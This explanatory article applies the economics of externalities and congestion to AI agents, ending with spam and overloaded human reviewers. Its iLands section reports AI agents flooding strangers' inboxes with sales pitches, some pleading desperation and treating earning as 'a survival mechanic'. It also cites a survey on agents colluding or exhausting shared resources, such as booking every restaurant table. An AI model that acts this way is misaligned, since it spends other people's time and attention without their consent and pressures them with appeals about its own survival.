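# The combined side effects of many modestly profit-seeking agents

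## What an aggregate externality is

An aggregate externality is the total harm that many agents' separate actions impose on people who had no say in them. It can be large even when each agent's share is too small to notice. Economists developed the idea to explain factory smoke, worn roads and overgrazed land, and writers on artificial intelligence have more recently applied it to software that acts on its owner's behalf.

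Suppose ten thousand small firms each set up a program to find customers. Each program sends five polite sales emails a day to people in a pool of 1,000 purchasing managers, and its owner would be content with one sale a month. A manager needs about ten seconds to skim an email and delete it, so one program takes up fifty seconds of other people's time a day, spread over five managers. Hardly anyone would complain. Together, though, the programs send 50,000 emails a day, or fifty to each manager, and use up about 139 hours of the managers' time. After a few weeks the managers stop opening mail from strangers. They now miss the occasional offer they would have wanted, along with a new supplier's warning about a faulty part, and the firms lose the way of finding customers that they all relied on.

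An *agent* here is a person, firm or program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and an *AI agent* is such a program built on an AI model. The firms' programs are *modestly profit-seeking agents* because each wants some commercial gain, such as one sale or a small margin, but does not try to maximise it regardless of the consequences. An *externality* is a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it and are neither compensated nor charged for it. The *private cost* of an email is what the sender pays to send it, perhaps a fraction of a cent. Its *social cost* also includes ten seconds of a manager's time and any effect on the manager's willingness to open the next email.

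The managers' willingness to read is a *commons*, a shared resource that use can degrade or exhaust. Server capacity and trust in search results are commons too. *Congestion* is the loss of value to all users as use of a limited resource approaches or exceeds its capacity. In the email case, congestion hurts the senders as well as the managers, because each program's messages make the managers less likely to read the others'.

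### Harms that look similar

When a single bad actor does great damage, for instance by releasing a computer virus, the obvious response is to find and stop them. That would barely help with the emails, because shutting down any one program would save the managers only fifty seconds out of 139 hours.

Agents can also coordinate against outsiders, as sellers do when they agree to keep prices high. Each member of such a group benefits when the others keep to the agreement. The email programs have no agreement, and each would do better if the others stopped sending email.

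The harm people most often confuse with an externality is a loss that works only through prices. Suppose a freelance translator charges $300 for a job, using time she could sell elsewhere for $200. Worried about competition from software, she cuts her price to $250. She loses $50 and her client gains $50, so there is no overall loss. Then a bot's owner, whose costs are $100, offers equally good work for $120, and she loses the job. Compared with the start, she is $100 worse off, the client is $180 better off and the bot's owner makes $20. The overall gain is $100 because the job now costs $100 to do instead of $200.

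The English economist Arthur Pigou made this argument about new machinery a century ago in *The Economics of Welfare*. He reasoned that when the price falls, buyers gain whatever the old producers lose. Counting the producers' loss as a social cost would justify making railways compensate canals, or holding back electric light to protect the gasworks. Economists call such losses *pecuniary externalities* and do not usually treat them as inefficient. Many leave them out of the definition of an externality. Jean-Jacques Laffont's definition, for example, which the Cato Institute quotes from a standard economics dictionary, covers only effects that do not work through the price system. The managers' lost hours are different because nobody else gains them.

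Still, nobody compensates the translator. *Efficient* means only that the gains exceed the losses, not that the result is fair. *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities* recounts that the philosophers Richard Endörfer and Hayden Wilkinson both argued in 2022 that harms through prices are in some sense morally problematic. The efficiency argument also assumes that prices reflect what buyers want, and AI agents could weaken that link. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that software which shops for people will sometimes misjudge their preferences. Prices stay informative if each buyer is small relative to the market and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But if many shopping agents share a bias, such as favouring one marketplace, prices can drift away from what people want, which creates a real inefficiency as well as a transfer.

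### Smoke, cattle and pasture

Pigou's larger subject was the gap between what an investor gains from an activity and what society gains from it. The gap opens when someone sells a service to one person and incidentally harms others who have no practical way to claim compensation. He gave the examples of rabbits that overrun a neighbour's land from a game preserve and motor cars that wear out the roads. His most useful example here is in a note on coal smoke. In 1918 an advisory board compared the cost of washing clothes in working-class homes in smoky Manchester and in clean Harrogate. The Manchester households spent an extra sevenpence halfpenny a week on fuel and washing materials. Across the city this came to more than £290,000 a year, not counting labour, although each chimney must have added a negligible amount to any one household's bill.

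Pigou suggested that the state tax activities that cause harms like these, much as Britain already taxed petrol and motor cars and spent the proceeds on roads. He was also suspicious of advertising, because when rivals make equal efforts to draw customers from each other, the efforts cancel out and everyone ends up where they would have been anyway, minus the money spent. He had fairly large firms in mind, and he acknowledged that some advertising tells people about things they would want. Likewise, one or two of the fifty sales emails may be worth reading.

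Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, thought that Pigou's followers had framed the question badly. He argued that harm is reciprocal, since protecting a farmer's crops from a rancher's cattle imposes a loss on the rancher, and that what matters is which loss is greater. In his example, two steers destroy three tons of crops a year and three steers destroy six, at a dollar a ton. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him an extra $3. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, and the rancher forgoes that money if he keeps it. In both cases he keeps the third steer only if it brings in more than $3 beyond its other costs. The herd ends up the same size whoever has the legal right, though the right determines who pays whom.

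This holds when bargaining costs nothing, an assumption Coase called very unrealistic. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. He thought government regulation was most likely to be worthwhile when a nuisance such as smoke affects many people. He also warned that regulation has its own costs, which will often exceed the gain from acting.

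The email case is especially poorly suited to bargaining, because there are ten million possible pairs of sender and manager and each pair has only a few seconds at stake. *Externalities* (Helbling 2017), an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, lists further conditions for a successful bargain, including well-defined property rights, but it is far from clear who holds the right to a stranger's attention.

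The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its familiar name in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A herdsman who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps the whole gain from it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Each therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin saw pollution as the same problem in reverse, with people putting something harmful into the commons instead of taking something useful out. Private property can protect a pasture, but he observed that it tends to favour pollution, since a factory owner on a riverbank easily comes to believe he has a natural right to muddy the water. Unwanted email is more like polluting the river than overgrazing the pasture. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", meaning rules that people accept as a group because they want everyone else bound too.

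Hardin's herdsmen never talk to one another, but talking can reduce overuse. In *Beyond Markets and States*, a revised version of her 2009 Nobel lecture in economics, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom reported laboratory experiments on shared resources. Isolated, anonymous participants took too much, roughly as Hardin would have predicted. When the experimenters let them talk, they took less and earned more in total, even though game theory predicts that talk alone should change nothing. Large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and of forests around the world also challenge the presumption that governments always look after such resources better than the users do.

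So self-interest alone does not ruin a commons. Much also depends on the conditions under which people meet. The ten thousand email programs have no ties to one another and no shared rules, so they look much more like the isolated laboratory participants than like Nepalese farmers who share a canal.

### The idea in writing on AI

Samuel Hammond's essay *Polluting the Agentic Commons* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) helped to bring this idea into discussions of AI by warning of an "agentic tragedy of the commons". He imagines a rejected lover who gives a malicious bot a profile of his former partner and tells it to terrorise her. The bot copies itself onto thousands of computers, the man finds that he cannot call it off, and the woman downloads a bot of her own for revenge. Hammond argues that a small minority of people behaving like this could spoil things for everyone, using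 abilities that mostly existed already. His bots are meant to do harm, whereas the ten thousand email programs spoil the commons without any malice, and only because nearly all of them contribute.

The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents that share a goal fail to act together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people would prefer competition, as in a market.

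Aggregate externalities fall mostly under what Hammond and colleagues call conflict, which is any outcome among agents with partly different goals where some alternative would leave at least one of them better off and none worse off. They explicitly include the depletion of a common resource. One of their examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. They also expect profit-seeking companies to deploy agents that use communication networks, web services and roads, and warn that without some form of governance the agents could quickly deplete these resources.

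The fit is good where the agents spoil a resource they need themselves, as the email senders do, and looser where only outsiders are harmed. If managers kept reading every email, the senders would have no reason to regret the outcome, and it would be a conflict only if the managers were counted among the parties.

Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors that make failures more likely:

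- information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others do not
- network effects, where small changes in the agents or their connections alter the behaviour of the whole group
- selection pressures, which favour some kinds of agent over others
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops
- problems of commitment and trust
- emergent agency, where a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has
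- multi-agent security, meaning new openings for attack

They link common-resource problems to selection pressures and to commitment and trust. That seems right for the emails, since a firm that holds back loses business to firms that don't, and no firm can credibly promise that the others will hold back. They classify the stock-market crash of May 2010 under network effects and destabilising dynamics. Network effects probably apply to the emails too, because of how AI agents differ from human sales staff.

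The forum post *The Agentic Clusterfuck* imagines a freely available AI agent that can cover its own computing costs and earn a little on top. Although each agent earns little, it is instructed to make as much money as possible. If the return beat other investments, people would have a strong reason to launch huge numbers of these agents, and the by-products of their schemes would flood the internet. The post gives about a 35% chance of something vaguely like this happening within a few years, which is a personal guess. Commenters replied that margins might narrow quickly as more people joined in. How far that would limit the damage depends on what each extra agent costs to run.

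### What AI agents change

The most obvious difference between human and AI senders is the cost of each email. Someone who writes sales emails by hand might spend a dollar's worth of time on each. If a sale brings $50 in profit, they need one sale in fifty emails to break even. An AI agent that sends an email for a tenth of a cent needs one in 50,000. The manager who receives the email loses ten seconds either way. Lower transaction costs could also help. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to reduce the friction in transactions substantially, and software might one day strike the millions of tiny bargains that Coase's approach would require, though the question of who owns what would remain.

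Speed matters because the customs and rules that Ostrom studied need time to form, but an assistant can book up a town's restaurants before any owner notices a pattern. Networks of AI agents may also grow much larger than networks of people because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, anyone can copy software quickly and easily. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents less than a week after its launch, according to Krebs on Security (2026). They had posted somewhat more than 100,000 messages, which suggests that most had posted nothing, so registrations are a poor guide to activity. Web traffic is a somewhat better guide, and Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) reported that bots' share of it grew rapidly in 2025.

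Many agents are also copies of a few models. Training a leading model costs so much that Hammond and colleagues expect a great many agents to run on a small number of similar models. This can lead to *correlated behaviour*, in which agents act alike at the same time because they share models, data or signals, without any agreement. Suppose the ten thousand email programs run on three models, and each program asks its model which managers are most likely to buy. The answers may well be much the same. If every program gets the same hundred names, those managers receive 500 emails a day each and the other nine hundred receive none, although each program still sends only five.

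## How small private gains add up to a large loss

Each of the ten thousand email programs sent a fixed five messages a day. Real senders tend to send more while messages are profitable and stop when they aren't, so estimating how bad the crowding gets requires a model in which the volume can grow.

### A crowded channel

Suppose V messages a day go out through some channel, such as sales email to purchasing managers, and together produce this many sales:

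sales per day = aV / (1 + V/K)

Here a is the chance that a message leads to a sale when hardly anyone else is sending, and K measures the channel's capacity. When V equals K, that chance falls to a/2. When V is far above K, sales level off just below aK a day, because readers have limited attention and needs. Each sale is worth v to the sender, and each message costs c.

The average message earns av/(1 + V/K). While that exceeds c, somebody can make money by sending one more, since a newcomer's message does as well as anyone else's. Volume therefore grows until the average return equals the cost. This is the *free-entry equilibrium*, the point at which one more action no longer pays for the agent that takes it, so activity stops growing:

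V* = K(av/c − 1)

A single firm that owned the whole channel would stop sooner. It would notice that an extra message makes all its other messages slightly less effective, and would count only what the message adds to total sales. That marginal return is av/(1 + V/K)², which is smaller than the average. The senders' joint profit peaks where the marginal return equals the cost:

V° = K(√(av/c) − 1)

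Suppose a is 1%, v is $20 and K is a million messages a day. A message in an empty channel earns av = $0.20 on average. The table compares a message that costs five cents, perhaps because a person spends a little time on it, with one that costs a fifth of a cent.

| Per day | c = $0.05 | c = $0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume with the highest joint profit, V° | K = 1 million | 9K = 9 million |
| Joint profit at V° | $50,000 | $162,000 |
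| Volume under free entry, V* | 3K = 3 million | 99K = 99 million |
| Sales under free entry | 7,500 | 9,900 |
| Spending on messages under free entry | $150,000 | $198,000 |
| Joint profit under free entry | $0 | $0 |

In both cases, free entry reduces the senders' profit to zero. Cheaper messages more than triple the profit they could make by acting together, but competition eliminates all of it. They spend more in total than when each message cost 25 times as much.

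Gordon (1954) argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* that overfishing occurs because the sea yields no economic rent, the surplus an owner could collect by limiting use. Boats keep joining an open fishery as long as the average catch covers the cost of a trip, and by the time they stop, the surplus is gone.

Catovic (2026), in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, derived an equation of the same form for software developers who compete for users' attention. In his example, users have 10,000 units of attention, and each developer pays 1 to build a product and earns 1 per unit of attention. A thousand developers would each make a profit of about 8, but 9,900 enter and make no profit. Catovic argued that even if AI assistants relieved the shortage of attention by evaluating products for people, new developers would absorb the extra attention until profits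 were back at zero. Similarly, if K doubles in the message model, so does the volume, and the average message still earns only its cost.

These figures leave out the readers' time. At ten seconds a message, readers spend 275,000 hours a day on 99 million messages, compared with about 8,300 hours on three million. The additional 96 million messages bring in 2,400 more sales, worth $48,000 to the senders, or about 18 cents for each extra hour of reading. Ten seconds is surely too long for a channel this crowded, since most people would delete most messages unread, but even at one second each, the 99 million messages would take 27,500 hours a day.

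Suppose instead that each message takes five cents' worth of its reader's time. If we ignore what buyers gain from their purchases, the best volume for senders and readers together is about 960,000 cheap messages a day, roughly a hundredth of what free entry produces. The textbook way to correct such an excess is a *corrective charge*, a fee equal to the cost that an action imposes on others.

Hadfield and Koh leave open whether AI agents searching on people's behalf could cause "equilibrium congestion" that erases the benefit of cheaper search. In the message model, congestion erases the senders' entire benefit, but buyers may still gain overall if they value the 2,400 extra purchases highly enough.

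### Why a sender barely notices the shared cost

When the channel carries a million messages a day and each costs five cents to send, the average message earns ten cents. One more message makes its sender a profit of five cents, but it also reduces the combined earnings of all the others by five cents, so the senders as a group gain nothing.

If a thousand equal senders share the channel, the one who sends the extra message bears only a thousandth of that five-cent loss, or 0.005 cents, through its other messages. It expects to gain 4.995 cents, so it sends the message. Hardin's herdsmen are in the same position, since each of N equal users bears only 1/N of the damage he does. An agent could know the exact damage and still find its own share too small to affect the decision.

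Breaking up a monopoly sender, or letting in one rival, does much of the damage that thousands of newcomers would do. A single firm sends a million messages. Two equal firms, each choosing its most profitable volume given what the other sends, send 1.7 million in total. Ten firms send 2.7 million and a hundred send 2.97 million, compared with three million under free entry. If messages cost a fifth of a cent, a single firm would send nine million and two firms about 50 million.

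In a very crowded channel, most of what an extra message earns comes from sales that other senders would have made. In the cheap free-entry case, the share is 99%. These diverted sales are only a transfer, like the translator's lost job, but society does lose the money spent on diverting them and the time readers spend on the messages.

### What happens when each agent wants only one sale

The senders so far take any profit they can find. Suppose instead that N agents each want one sale a day and stop as soon as they have it. Total sales are then N, and solving the sales equation for the volume gives

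V = N / (a − N/K)

With the same response rate of 1% and capacity of a million, the agents need to send:

| Agents, each wanting one sale | Messages per agent | Total messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 111 | about 111,000 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 1 million |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 9 million |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 99 million |
| 10,000 | no volume suffices | – |

An agent alone in the channel would need to send about 100 messages to make a sale, and a thousand agents would interfere little with one another. At 9,000 agents, each has to send about 1,000. If messages cost a fifth of a cent, each agent spends $2 to make a $20 sale, and their joint profit is the $162,000 maximum from the earlier table. Adding 900 more agents multiplies the total number of messages by eleven and eliminates the profit. The 9,900 modest agents then send exactly as many messages as unlimited profit-seekers would, although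 none has raised its target.

Modest targets therefore limit the harm only while they add up to no more than the channel's capacity, here 10,000 sales a day. Beyond that, the outcome depends on what agents do when they miss their targets. If they stop once messages lose money on average, the volume stays at 99 million messages. If their owners have told them to keep going until they make a sale, they continue until their budgets run out. Agents that stop when they start losing money stop sooner if messages cost more. At five cents a message, an agent breaks even at 400 messages per sale, which the channel reaches with 7,500 agents and three million messages.

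An owner could also express modesty as a limit on messages. The original email programs have such a limit and send five a day however poor the response, whereas a program with a sales target sends more as the response gets worse. Owners of either kind would probably describe their programs as restrained.

### How far to trust the model

The model is an illustration, not an estimate for any real channel. It assumes that:

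- all messages are equally good and all senders have the same costs
- everyone uses one channel, whose capacity is fixed
- the response rate depends only on that day's volume, along one particular curve
- senders know what an average message earns and adjust at once
- no filter or platform stands between senders and readers

Relaxing these assumptions can make the loss smaller or larger. A good filter would prevent much of the loss to readers. Memory would make things worse, because managers who have learned to ignore strangers' emails may go on ignoring them after the volume falls. The shape of the curve matters near the limit, since some systems, such as servers, work normally until they are almost full and then fail quickly. The result for modest agents holds whatever the shape of the curve, because if total sales have a ceiling, targets that add up to more than the ceiling cannot all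 be met.

Differences in quality and popularity also change who loses. Catovic simulated a market of 800,000 app publishers in which popular products attract still more users. When he set this effect to a moderate strength, the top 1% of publishers received 69% of downloads, close to the real App Store's figure of about 70%, and the median publisher received about 1% of the mean. With differences in quality alone, the top 1% received only 9%. He tried several strengths and chose the one that matched best, so the match is weak evidence for the model. The simulation does illustrate how average profit can be zero while a few publishers gain a lot and a great many lose.

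### Congestion games

Computer scientists study this kind of crowding through *congestion games*, in which players choose among shared resources and each player's cost depends on how many others choose the same ones, not on who they are. The *price of anarchy* measures the damage from selfish choices by dividing the total cost when everyone chooses selfishly by the lowest possible total cost.

In the standard example, which *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) credits to Pigou, two roads connect the same two places. One is long and wide and always takes an hour. The other is short and narrow, and its travel time is proportional to its traffic, reaching an hour if every driver uses it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour. If half the drivers switched to the wide road, they would still spend an hour, but the rest would spend only half an hour. The average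 would fall to three-quarters of an hour, which makes the price of anarchy 1 ÷ 3/4, or 4/3. This better arrangement would not last, because each driver on the wide road could save time by moving back.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio on any road network if travel times rise linearly with traffic, so selfish routing adds at most a third to total travel time. They assumed a very large number of drivers who, much like the email senders, are selfish but not malicious.

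The guarantee fails when delays rise more steeply. If the time on the narrow road is the tenth power of the share of drivers using it, the ratio is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power increases. Roughgarden and Tardos found a weaker guarantee that also covers steep delays. When drivers each choose their own fastest route, their total travel time is never more than that of twice as much traffic routed in the best possible way.

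A more basic difference is that the number of trips in these games is fixed. Each driver makes one trip however good the road is, whereas an email sender can always send another message. The 4/3 ceiling therefore doesn't apply to email, where joint profit falls from its maximum to zero and the ratio between the two has no upper limit.

New road capacity can even make every trip slower. In an example called Braess's paradox, drivers split evenly between two routes, and each trip takes an hour and a half. A new link that takes no time to cross then joins the midpoints of the two routes. Each driver now does best by taking the narrow, easily congested stretch of each route and using the link to cross between them. Once everyone does this, both stretches fill up and every trip takes two hours.

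*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) also applies the framework to finance. Traders choose which signals to trade on, and each signal becomes less valuable to its users as more traders adopt it. The theory predicts that traders will crowd most into signals that are both valuable and easy to compute from public data. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) uses the two-road game to test AI agents.

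Some drivers are modest in that they *satisfice*, or accept any route that is good enough. Takalloo and Kwon (2019), in *On the Price of Satisficing in Network User Equilibria*, observed that the total travel time of such drivers can be lower or higher than that of drivers who always take the fastest route, and derived a bound on how much higher it can be.

*How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which drivers save time by tolerating slightly slower routes. Ten copies of the two-road network are placed end to end. Selfish drivers take the narrow road at every stage and need ten hours. If each driver instead takes the wide road once, with a tenth of the drivers doing so at each stage, every trip takes 9.1 hours. Any one driver could still cut their own trip to nine hours by always taking the narrow road. Each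 driver therefore accepts a route about 1% slower than the fastest available, and every trip is 9% shorter than when all drivers are selfish.

This takes coordination, however. In their example, the drivers' detours are spread perfectly over the ten stages, which a navigation app might manage but uncoordinated drivers probably would not. Cheng and Jiang proved that the same small tolerance can raise total travel time by a similar proportion on some networks. When delays are linear and the tolerance is 1%, total travel time can rise or fall by at most roughly 10%. On networks without cross-links like the one in Braess's paradox, the rise is at most 1%.

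### Models of AI-made content

Two theoretical papers by Yukun Zhang and Tianyang Zhang extend the argument from messages to articles, images and other content. In one, the harm comes from the volume of AI content, which makes good work harder to find, while in the other, much of the content is itself misleading.

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models the crowding version of this problem. Consumers choose between human work, AI content and buying nothing. AI content costs a twentieth as much to make as human work but reaches at most 65% of its quality. Clutter also leaves every buyer, including those who buy human work, worse off by β ln(1 + ηD), where D is the volume of AI content, β is how much clutter bothers people and η is a scaling factor.

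In the main comparison, AI does far more good than harm. The share of consumers who buy anything rises from 14% to 48%, because many could not afford human work. The message model leaves out this benefit to buyers. Total welfare, the combined gains of consumers and producers, rises by 261%. More AI content lowers welfare only if people are sensitive enough to clutter. When this sensitivity, β, is 0.5, welfare rises steadily with the volume of AI content. At higher values, welfare rises and then falls, and the fall is steep when β is about 2.5 or more.

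The paper doesn't settle the empirical question of which of these cases is closest to reality. Zhang and Zhang set β to 2.0, a value they say they calibrated to produce the rise and fall. They also ran a simulation with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers, in which the human creators nearly vanish before recovering to about 18% of their original number. They had searched for settings under which some humans would survive, so the recovery is partly a result of that search. Their headline figure of a 72% fall in the average price is also hard to reconcile with the prices and market shares they list, which imply a fall of about 42%.

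The penalty is logarithmic, so each extra item of AI content does less harm than the one before, and the model has no point at which the system suddenly breaks down. Marginal harm also falls in the message model once the volume passes K. An extra message costs the other senders five cents at a million messages a day but only about a fifth of a cent at 99 million, because by then they have little left to lose. A small marginal harm can therefore be a sign that most of the damage has already happened.

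*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) presented the misleading-content version earlier. Producers choose between high-quality content and low-quality content that may be false. AI can replace human labour in low-quality work but only assist it in high-quality work, so cheaper AI favours low-quality content. A single platform decides what to promote and moderate, and consumers decide whether to spend effort checking what they read.

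This market has three problems. Producers ignore the harm that false content does to readers and to trust. The platform earns money from attention and may promote content that is bad for its users. Consumers check too little because part of the benefit of checking goes to other people. The message model has an equivalent of the first problem but not of the other two.

Zhang and Zhang argue from this model that cheaper AI should increase pollution and reduce welfare, and they tested both predictions in simulations with 100 producers and 300 consumers. The simulations clearly support the first prediction. Low-quality content received 57% of all attention when AI cost 1.4 times the baseline, and 95% when it cost 0.6 times the baseline. But the correlation between welfare and the cost of AI was only 0.167 across 20 combinations of settings, which could easily be chance. This is little or no evidence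 that AI progress can harm welfare, although Zhang and Zhang describe it as robust support.

They also propose an index of information pollution, which had a correlation of −0.84 with welfare in one simulation. The correlation is strong partly because a measure of lost welfare makes up a quarter of the index's weight.

AI content could do harm even without crowding or deception. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models the damage that AI output does to later AI systems when it gets into their training data. AI still raises welfare for tasks with little reward, which people would otherwise leave undone. For well-rewarded tasks where this damage is severe, people and AI end up sharing the work in a stable mix that leaves society worse off than without AI. Each user's choice to rely on AI is sensible and adds almost nothing to the problem,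 as with the emails, but the harm comes later, to users of future models.

Zhang and Zhang chose the settings in both papers to be plausible and did not estimate them from data, a limitation they acknowledge in the earlier paper. Neither paper measures how much time people lose to unwanted content or how quickly they stop responding as its volume grows. Setting a realistic value for K in the message model requires the same information. Individual senders cannot easily supply it, because when replies fall they can't tell whether the channel has become more crowded or their own messages have become worse. Email providers and large platforms can supply it more easily because they can observe both the total volume and the response.

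## Unwanted messages and overloaded reviewers

A channel like email tends to fail in stages. Sending gets easier and volume rises. Readers use stricter filters or stop reading strangers' messages altogether, and either way they miss some good messages. Honest senders who get no answer give up. The remaining senders may send more to make up for the missing replies, and readers then filter even more strictly.

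A rise in volume is enough to force that tightening, even if the messages are no worse. Suppose an inbox receives ten wanted and ninety unwanted messages a day, and a filter removes 90% of the unwanted ones. Nine get through, so about half of the messages the reader sees are wanted. If unwanted mail grows tenfold, the same filter lets ninety through, and only one message in ten is wanted. To get back to nine, the filter has to remove 99% of the unwanted messages, which usually means removing more of the wanted ones too.

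### Email spam

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised for took in only about $200 million worldwide. Other people therefore lost about $100 for every dollar that spam brought in. The ratio of harm to profit was probably higher still, because this estimate compares American costs alone with worldwide revenue, before subtracting the spammers' expenses. A working version of the paper (Reiley and Rao, 2012) put the ratio at about three times that of car theft and at least a hundred times that of car pollution.

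Spam was profitable even though hardly anyone responded. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the paper it discusses, describes a study in which researchers infiltrated a botnet, a network of computers infected with malware, and tracked 345 million emails advertising pharmaceuticals. Blacklists stopped about three-quarters of the emails, and the remaining 82 million led to 28 attempted purchases. If each purchase had earned the spammer $50, the campaign would have brought in $1,400, or about $4 per million emails sent. Only a sender with almost no costs could profit at that rate, and spammers kept their costs down by using other people's computers.

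When many users marked a message as spam, email providers also removed other messages with the same words and links. Spammers then misspelled the words, rotated the links and marked their own mail as "not spam". In four months of Yahoo data from 2009, users who had never marked anything as spam cast 63% of the "not spam" votes. Providers also tried to keep spammers from opening accounts. Yahoo had about 2.5 million sign-ups a day in 2011, and it closed a quarter of the new accounts at once and another quarter within a week. When providers asked new users to read distorted letters to prove they were human, spammers hired people to read them. The price fell from nearly $10 per thousand in 2007 to $1 in 2009.

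The providers mostly won against spam. Around 2012, they stopped the overwhelming majority of roughly 100 billion spam emails a day before they reached even a junk folder. Courts and companies helped by going after the largest senders. In March 2011, Microsoft and its partners seized the computers that controlled Rustock, a botnet of more than a million machines, and global spam fell by a third. That worked because a single operation sent so much of the spam, whereas no single operation is behind the ten thousand sales programs in the earlier example.

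Even a successful defence leaves large losses and creates new problems. The $20 billion was the cost of spam with filters already running, and Rao and Reiley thought it would have been much higher without them. Filtering also costs large providers less per user, which helped to concentrate email in a few companies. The distorted letters became so hard to read that many genuine users failed the test.

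The filters relied heavily on repetition, since one complaint could help remove millions of nearly identical messages. AI models make it easy to write a different message for each recipient. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, noticed a sharp increase by May 2026 in emails that read as if someone had asked a model to find 500 writers and YouTubers and write a tailored pitch to each. These emails often mention obscure parts of the recipient's work. Sloan disliked them more than ordinary mass mailings because the personal interest is fake. They are also harder to filter, because a complaint about one is much less useful to a provider in identifying the next.

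### The iLands emails

In late August and September 2026, journalists, academics and software developers began to hear from AI agents looking for work. Many of the agents came from iLands, a platform where people create AI agents that have names, memories and budgets. An agent spends from its budget whenever it does something, and can top it up by earning money.

Smith (2026), who writes the newsletter Tedium, shared a post in which Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, explained the platform's finances. It had more than 27,000 agents, which each spent an average of about 230 tokens a day. These tokens are the platform's unit of account, and a thousand cover roughly $1 of computing, so an average agent cost about 23 cents a day and one $20 sale would pay for almost three months. New agents started with $3 to $10 in tokens. Those that ran out entered a recoverable state called Deep Rest, and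 173 agents were in it at the time. The company was paying much of the computing bill itself.

The agents sought very modest profits, but their emails often made their position sound desperate. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026), a report for the news site Futurism, quoted an agent called Yun that described looking for work as "a survival mechanic" and had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20. Yun's profile picture appeared to show a child.

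The agents offered a wide range of services. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes an agent that corrected a claim on the newsletter's error page and then offered to do research. It was one of several agents that wanted about $25. In *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, Codega (2026) describes receiving a pitch for a five-page fantasy game adventure. Things That Caught My Attention's *Dan, stop encouraging it* (2026) reprinted an email from an agent selling written descriptions of places it had looked at on Google Street View. Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) lists more offers, including a $20 fact check and a paid explanation of what an AI agent is.

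Some people heard from many senders, though no single sender bothered them much. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, told Koebler that he had received about forty emails in a week. Smith received more than a dozen in three days, and Futurism more than a dozen in six weeks. Koebler's publication, 404 Media, received three in the few hours it took to write the article. Nearly all of Sebo's emails began by mentioning his research. Many agents seem to have separately looked for people who might care about an AI agent's situation and come up with the same names, which is an example of correlated behaviour.

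The agents seem to have earned very little. Yun had no orders in 26 days, and the Street View agent had made no sales in 18. One agent emailed 404 Media to offer a story about how agents were selling and almost nobody was buying. In October, iLands listed some successes on its home page: $25 for a history of the Hoosac Tunnel in Massachusetts, $25 for playing a bassline, $100 for the rights to two songs, and a $105 contract that came from an agent's skill at spotting broken websites. The company chose these examples from 77,508 active agents, so the typical agent had probably earned nothing from outsiders.

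Tang apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. The company conducted the review itself, but the claim is plausible because the agents didn't need anyone to direct them. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* cites platform documentation that agents can have email addresses, research the public web and contact people if they have the necessary permissions. If thousands of agents have those abilities and a reason to earn money, many will think of writing to strangers.

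The company then added an unsubscribe link, which Koebler confirmed could stop either one kind of email or all email from iLands. Tang said the company was still reviewing limits on how often agents could write, ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person, and controls for people who wanted no contact. Stopping several agents from contacting the same person would have helped Sebo most, because limiting each agent to one email would barely have reduced the number he received.

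There is little evidence of the total volume. Neither Tang's post nor the company's home page says how many emails were sent, and the recipients who counted theirs were mostly people who write about technology or AI, whom such agents were especially likely to pick. If each of the 27,000 agents had sent one email a week, the total would have been about 3,900 a day, a tiny fraction of 100 billion. A few thousand emails can still be a nuisance if they get past the filters and go to the same few people. Many agents may never have contacted anyone. By October 23, only 5,210 had ever acted on an outside social network.

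Other agents behaved similarly without the platform. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) printed an email from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its operator had forbidden it to forge documents, borrow the operator's identity or claim to be human. The agent was honest and needed only $5.25 more, but it still emailed Schneier, a well-known security expert it had no connection with. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) described an agent called Kudzu, which wrote to 404 Media after failing to earn anything. Its owner had spent $147.17 on computing.

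### Where a person must review each item

An unwanted email takes a few seconds to delete, but someone who reviews job applications, research papers or bug reports has to read much further before rejecting one, and can't ignore the queue without missing the good ones. Kyle Kingsbury, whom the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, faced this problem in July 2025 as the host of a small online community. He suspected a market research company or its contractor of using an AI model to write plausible applications for accounts, which then posted links to the company's reports. He did not have time to investigate every applicant, and mistaken rejections would shut out real people.

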